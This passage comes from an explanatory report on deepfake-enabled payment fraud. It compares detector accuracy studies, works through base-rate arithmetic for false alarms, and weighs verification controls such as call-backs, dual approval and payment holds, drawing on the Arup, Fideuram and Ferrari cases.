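| Chandra and colleagues, best video detector | AUC (higher is better) | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Chandra and colleagues, best audio detector | AUC (higher is better) | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.92 |
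| Richings and colleagues, webcam video | AUC (higher is better) | 0.997 | 0.902 | 0.998 |
| Xue and colleagues, voices over apps | Equal error rate (lower is better) | 5.4% | 13.8% | 6.8% to 8.4% |

How long the benefit lasts is much less certain. Richings and colleagues attribute their drop to six months of progress in deepfakes, but the later version of the dataset also added a new kind of fake, which animates a single photograph. Some of its other fakes came from SimSwap, a face-swapping method published in 2020. The detector trained on the later version also did worse on the earlier one, wrongly flagging 24% of the real videos. Detectors can therefore do worse on unfamiliar material even when it is older.

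*Revisiting Deepfake Detection* (2025) is more pessimistic. It estimates that without updates, even a detector trained with the best strategy does no better than guessing within about three time steps. Those steps follow the release order of a handful of image generators, so they don't translate into months. By contrast, *Deepfake Detection that Generalizes Across Benchmarks* (2025) compares detectors trained on datasets from 2019, 2021 and 2025. The one trained on the varied 2019 dataset often matched or beat the others, including on many recent fakes. A company that retrains only on the latest fakes could therefore end up with a worse detector.

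Another approach is to retrain detectors continually. Miyachi and Uys (2026), in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, tested a detector built by their own company, BitMind. It draws on an open competition that rewards some participants for fakes that fool current detectors and others for detectors that catch them. On a fixed set of recent videos, the November 2025 version had an AUC of 0.864 and the April 2026 version had 0.936. The November version had not been trained on any fakes from the generators in the test, while later versions had been trained on other fakes from them, so the improvement shows the detector catching up with known generators.

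In their other experiment, which is more relevant to buyers, Miyachi and Uys froze the April version and ran it on fakes that participants made in late June and early July. It flagged 92% of the images and 80% of the videos, with no clear decline over the three weeks. This suggests that a detector can stay useful for at least about ten weeks without an update. But this stream contained no real videos, so the false alarm rate is unknown. At the same threshold, the detector wrongly flagged 14% of the real videos in Deepfake-Eval-2024 and caught 58% of the fakes. When they raised the threshold to allow only 1% false alarms, it caught 24%. They did not test audio.

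The test sets differ so much in difficulty that comparing the 65% of 2020 with the scores above 90% of 2026, or 99% with 69%, cannot show whether detectors are winning or losing. BitMind's April image detector had an AUC of 0.9999 on one public benchmark and 0.674 on frames from the 2020 challenge. Only tests that use the same detector or the same material can show a change over time, and few researchers have run them.

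The tests also provide little evidence about whether there is an arms race in the strict sense, in which criminals change their methods because detectors catch them. Most of the fakes came from tools designed for realism rather than for evading detectors, yet detectors still lost accuracy on them. BitMind's competition rewards people for fooling detectors, but its participants make images and video to order and don't have to hold a conversation or persuade anyone to send money.

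## Whether detecting a deepfake would stop the payment

Companies buy detectors to avoid losing money, but the tests described so far measure only whether software can tell real recordings from fake ones. Ho and colleagues argue that a good test score supports a claim about preventing fraud only if two other conditions hold. The detector must work on the channel the fraudster uses (external validity), and its warning must change what the employee does in time to stop the payment (consequential validity).

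The tests over phone lines and conferencing apps help show whether detectors work in real conditions (external validity). Even a perfect detector might not stop the payment (consequential validity). Its result could arrive after the payment, the employee could ignore it, or the company might offer no quick way to check the request. The detector could also be on the wrong line, as it would have been if Fideuram had installed one on its finance department's phones.

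### Measuring prevention

Ho and colleagues propose testing a defence on whole scenarios instead of clips. Each scenario sets out the channel, the people's roles, the action requested and the decision point, the moment when the recipient can complete that action. The attack prevention rate is the share of attacks in which the recipient never completes the requested action. The benign pass-through rate is the share of legitimate interactions that go ahead without unnecessary interruption. A system that interrupted every call could score 100% on prevention and zero on pass-through, so they want developers to publish both rates together.

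Some attacks fail even when there is no defence. If, for example, 60 of 100 staged attacks fail without a defence and 75 of 100 fail with one, the attack prevention rate is 75%, but the defence accounts for only 15 percentage points of it. Ho and colleagues recommend including a control group with no defence to measure that difference. They also recommend matching each attack with a genuine request that is just as urgent and comes from someone just as senior, because otherwise a system could do well by flagging urgent requests.

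Another of their measures is the decision margin, the time between the intervention and the decision point. In the reported frauds this margin was often long. The phone detectors that Delgado and colleagues tested needed 2 to 15 seconds of speech, while the caller gave the British energy firm an hour to pay. Arup's employee made the transfers over a week, so even a specialist's report the next day might have saved some of the money.

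Software could also analyse the conversation itself. Ho and colleagues suggest looking for claims of authority that company records contradict, departures from normal procedure, and pressure tactics such as urgency and secrecy. In their invented example, a supposed chief executive asks for a transfer, says the normal process does not apply and refuses to let the employee consult the finance chief. These cues do not depend on how the caller produced the voice, so they would also apply to a human mimic. But a real executive with a deadline may behave similarly, and the software would have to process confidential conversations.

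Ho and colleagues have not built such a benchmark or shown that people can label these cues consistently. They propose comparing four set-ups (no automated defence, a detector, conversation analysis, and both together), which would show how many payments a detector's warnings prevent, but they do not estimate that number.

### Ten frauds in a million calls

The base rate is the share of examined calls that are fake. When it is very low, even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. The table gives an invented example in which a detector catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 1% of genuine calls.

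| | Every call | Only calls that request a payment |
|---|---|---|
| Calls screened | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Fraudulent calls | 10 | 10 |
| Fraudulent calls flagged | 9 | 9 |
| Genuine calls flagged | about 10,000 | about 10 |
| Share of alarms that are right | about 0.1% | about 47% |

The detector and the frauds are the same in both columns. Screening only the payment calls leaves 999,000 genuine calls unscreened, which avoids almost all of the false alarms. To get the same result while screening every call, the vendor would have to cut the false alarm rate a thousandfold, to 0.001%, without missing any more fakes.

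An ordinary company probably sees far fewer than ten frauds in 1,000 payment calls. Ho and colleagues apply the same error rates to 100 attacks in 100,000 interactions and get about eleven false alarms for every attack stopped. The assumed 1% false-alarm rate also has to apply to a whole call, not to each of the many scores a detector may give during it.

A detector is therefore most useful on the phones and in the meetings of people who can release money, and only when a payment is at stake. But it should not be limited to calls that make new requests. Software with that limit might have skipped the lawyer's call at Fideuram, which confirmed an instruction that had arrived by text. One solution is that when an employee enters a large transfer or a new payee, the system looks up the detector's scores for the calls that led to it.

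How much disruption a false alarm causes depends on the response to it. If each one leads to a five-minute call to the supposed sender, ten false alarms take less than an hour and 10,000 take more than 800 hours. Ho and colleagues note that more false alarms may be justified when an alarm prompts a call before a high-value transfer than when it blocks routine calls.

A company could also skip the detector and make that call for all 1,000 payment requests, which would take about 83 hours. Relying on the detector would reduce the work to 19 calls but let one fraud through. If that fraud cost €220,000, the amount the British energy firm sent, the loss would average about €220 for each of the 981 requests the detector did not flag. Five minutes of an employee's time costs far less, so the company should check those requests too. If frauds were a hundred times rarer, the average loss would be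 about €2, and the company could reasonably rely on the detector for €220,000 payments, but checking every request would still be worth it for transfers in the millions.

### Checks on the request

This calculation assumes that the check works. In a call-back check, an employee confirms a request by contacting the supposed sender through a separate channel already known to be theirs. In *Stop training staff to spot the fake*, a post for a technology consultancy, Heaton (2026) advises companies to call a number already in their own records, never one given in the request. He claims this habit alone "defeats nearly all of this" but gives no figures.

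The reported cases offer some support for checking a request with the real company before paying. The energy firm's manager and the Arup employee both uncovered the fraud by contacting the real company, but only after they had paid. The check also has to reach the person being impersonated. If Fideuram's finance department had called its chairman, he would have confirmed the transfers because he believed they were genuine. Only a call to Messina would have exposed the false message sent in his name.

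Heaton also recommends that two people approve any new payee or change of bank details, and that at least one of them not have received the original request. A fraudster then has to deceive two people, which is harder if they must be reached through different channels. Holmes, a lawyer who reviewed the Arup case, thinks two-step verification of payment instructions might have prevented the loss, though he concedes that the details are unclear. The safeguard fails if the second approver trusts the first without checking, and it is weak if the first is the second's boss and has asked for secrecy.

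Delaying payments to new payees gives people time to notice a mistake. An interviewee in Construction Briefing warns that stolen money is probably gone within seconds of reaching the fraudsters' account, and wants companies to make doubtful payments harder to complete immediately. A one-day hold might have saved much of Fideuram's money, because the bank noticed the irregular transfers quickly. It would probably have helped Arup less, because its employee kept making payments for a week before checking with head office. Companies also need exceptions for urgent payments, and an impostor can ask for one.

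A question that only the real person could answer stopped an attempted deepfake fraud at Ferrari in July 2024. *Ferrari exec foils deepfake attempt by asking the scammer a question* (Lepido, 2024) reports that an executive received WhatsApp messages from an unfamiliar number about a secret acquisition, apparently sent by the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. A caller who convincingly imitated Vigna's southern Italian accent then said the deal required a currency-hedge transaction. The executive asked which book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier, and the call ended abruptly. The account comes from unnamed people familiar with the episode, and Ferrari declined to comment.

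The executive had two advantages that many employees lack. He knew Vigna well enough to share a recent memory with him, whereas a junior accountant may never have spoken to the chief executive. He was also already suspicious, partly because of the request and partly because of slightly mechanical intonations in the voice. A personal question is less secure if the answer appears in a hacked mailbox or on social media, and a real executive can fail the test by forgetting what he recommended last week.

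Requiring something the impostor cannot fake over a call may be more reliable. Ho and colleagues describe a 2026 case in Japan in which a job applicant suspected of using a deepfake withdrew when the employer required them to appear in person. But few companies can ask this of a chief executive on another continent.

Under the C2PA standard, cameras and editing programs can attach a digitally signed record of where a file came from, and the signature reveals later tampering. But re-encoding the file or capturing it from a screen can remove the record. Video conferencing re-encodes everything it transmits, so a participant could not expect a record to survive even in genuine footage. A missing record is therefore weak evidence of a fake. A valid record establishes only the file's origin, so an employee would still not know whether the person in it had the authority to order a payment.

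### What vendors, advisers and Arup recommend

Companies that sell live-call detection emphasise the employee who suspects nothing. Pindrop argues in its sales material that companies designed their existing controls to keep attackers out, not to establish whether a voice or face on a call is real. *Deepfakes become a board priority once an executive falls for one* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that only 10% of security teams in Pindrop's survey reported having defences built for deepfakes. That figure may show an unmet need, but it is not evidence that the products work. Neural Defend and BitMind have published tests of their detectors' accuracy and speed on recordings or images, but those tests do not measure whether a warning changed anyone's decision.

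Gartner, a research and advisory firm, puts more weight on the request. It surveyed 297 senior security leaders between March and May 2026 and found that, in the previous 12 months, 41% had recorded at least one incident involving a deepfake on an employee's audio call, and 36% had recorded one on a video call (Poireault, 2026, *CISOs Must Update Incident Response Playbooks for Multimodal Deepfakes*). Email attacks were more common, at 79%. Hinton (2026), in *Four In Ten CISOs Have Met A Deepfake On A Work Call*, points out that the survey counted attempts that staff detected as well as successful ones, so it measures exposure, not loss.

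Earlier Gartner research, which Computer Weekly cites, gave almost the same figures, 43% for audio and 37% for video. The difference is well within the sampling error of a survey this size, so the two surveys are no evidence that the share of organisations encountering deepfake calls is growing. Each affected organisation might still be receiving more calls.

Gartner advises companies to stop teaching employees to "spot the fake" and to make verification the normal response to any consequential request. It also recommends trusted channels for authorising payments and stronger authentication for the staff involved. A survey by Tandem, which sells compliance software, gives this advice some support. *1 in 4 financial institutions report deepfake incidents* (Wilson, 2026) reports that only 8% of the survey's 85 respondents from US financial institutions were highly confident that their employees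 could identify AI scams. Confidence doesn't measure ability, but the listeners in Barrington and colleagues' experiment did perform poorly.

The advice still leaves a role for detectors. Gartner's *Deepfake Detection Market* calls detection "a core business requirement", which is close to what vendors say. Gartner's more specific *Deepfake Detection* treats real-time detectors as a useful source of risk signals in automated biometric checks, though not one to rely on alone, and recommends stronger business processes for conversations between people. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Deepfake Attacks Hit Two-Thirds of Businesses*, the Gartner analyst Akif Khan encourages companies to consider detectors built into Microsoft Teams or Zoom, but adds that there have been few large deployments to judge them by.

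Ho and colleagues also see detection as one signal among several. They would rather give an employee an easy way to verify the caller than a confidence score during a call. A finance clerk who sees a score of 70% still has to decide whether to hang up on the chief executive. With a button that rings the executive's known number, the clerk could check who is calling.

Arup's chief information officer, Rob Greig, calls the fraud "technology-enhanced social engineering" in the World Economic Forum's *This happens more frequently than people realize* (2025). Out of curiosity, he later spent about 45 minutes making a live deepfake of himself with open-source software, but did not find it very convincing. He advises questioning what one sees, tracking who has access to what, watching for irregular activity inside the organisation and rehearsing a response to incidents in general. Much of this concerns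 limiting the damage after an attack. After the money had gone, Arup used its monitoring to establish that the criminals had not compromised its systems.

The main weakness of verification is that employees may skip it under pressure. Info-Tech Research Group's *Deepfake Cyberattacks Exploit Human Trust and Bypass Traditional Defenses* warns that they may resist inconvenient checks, especially when a request seems to come from a trusted leader. Heaton expects most employees to pay and risk losing the money rather than challenge the request and risk insulting a real director. He wants directors to promise in writing that they will not mind a call-back, and to publicly support the first employee who delays a genuine request. Hinton notes that insurers can read a documented call-back procedure, but also mentions a claim that failed because a security control the company had declared was absent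 when the loss occurred.

The best argument for a detector is that it can work even when the employee isn't suspicious. The Arup employee doubted the original message but stopped doubting after seeing familiar faces on the video conference. An alarm during the conference might have revived those doubts, much as the odd intonations did at Ferrari. But a detector that misses a fake could make employees less suspicious, if they take the lack of an alarm as proof that the caller is genuine.

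An employee under pressure can ignore a detector's alarm as easily as they can skip a call to verify the request. A company could reduce that risk by having its payment system hold every large transfer to a new payee until a second person, who was not on the original call, has phoned the person who supposedly requested it. The system could also hold smaller payments and payments to familiar payees when the detector raises an alarm, since checking all of them would take too much time.
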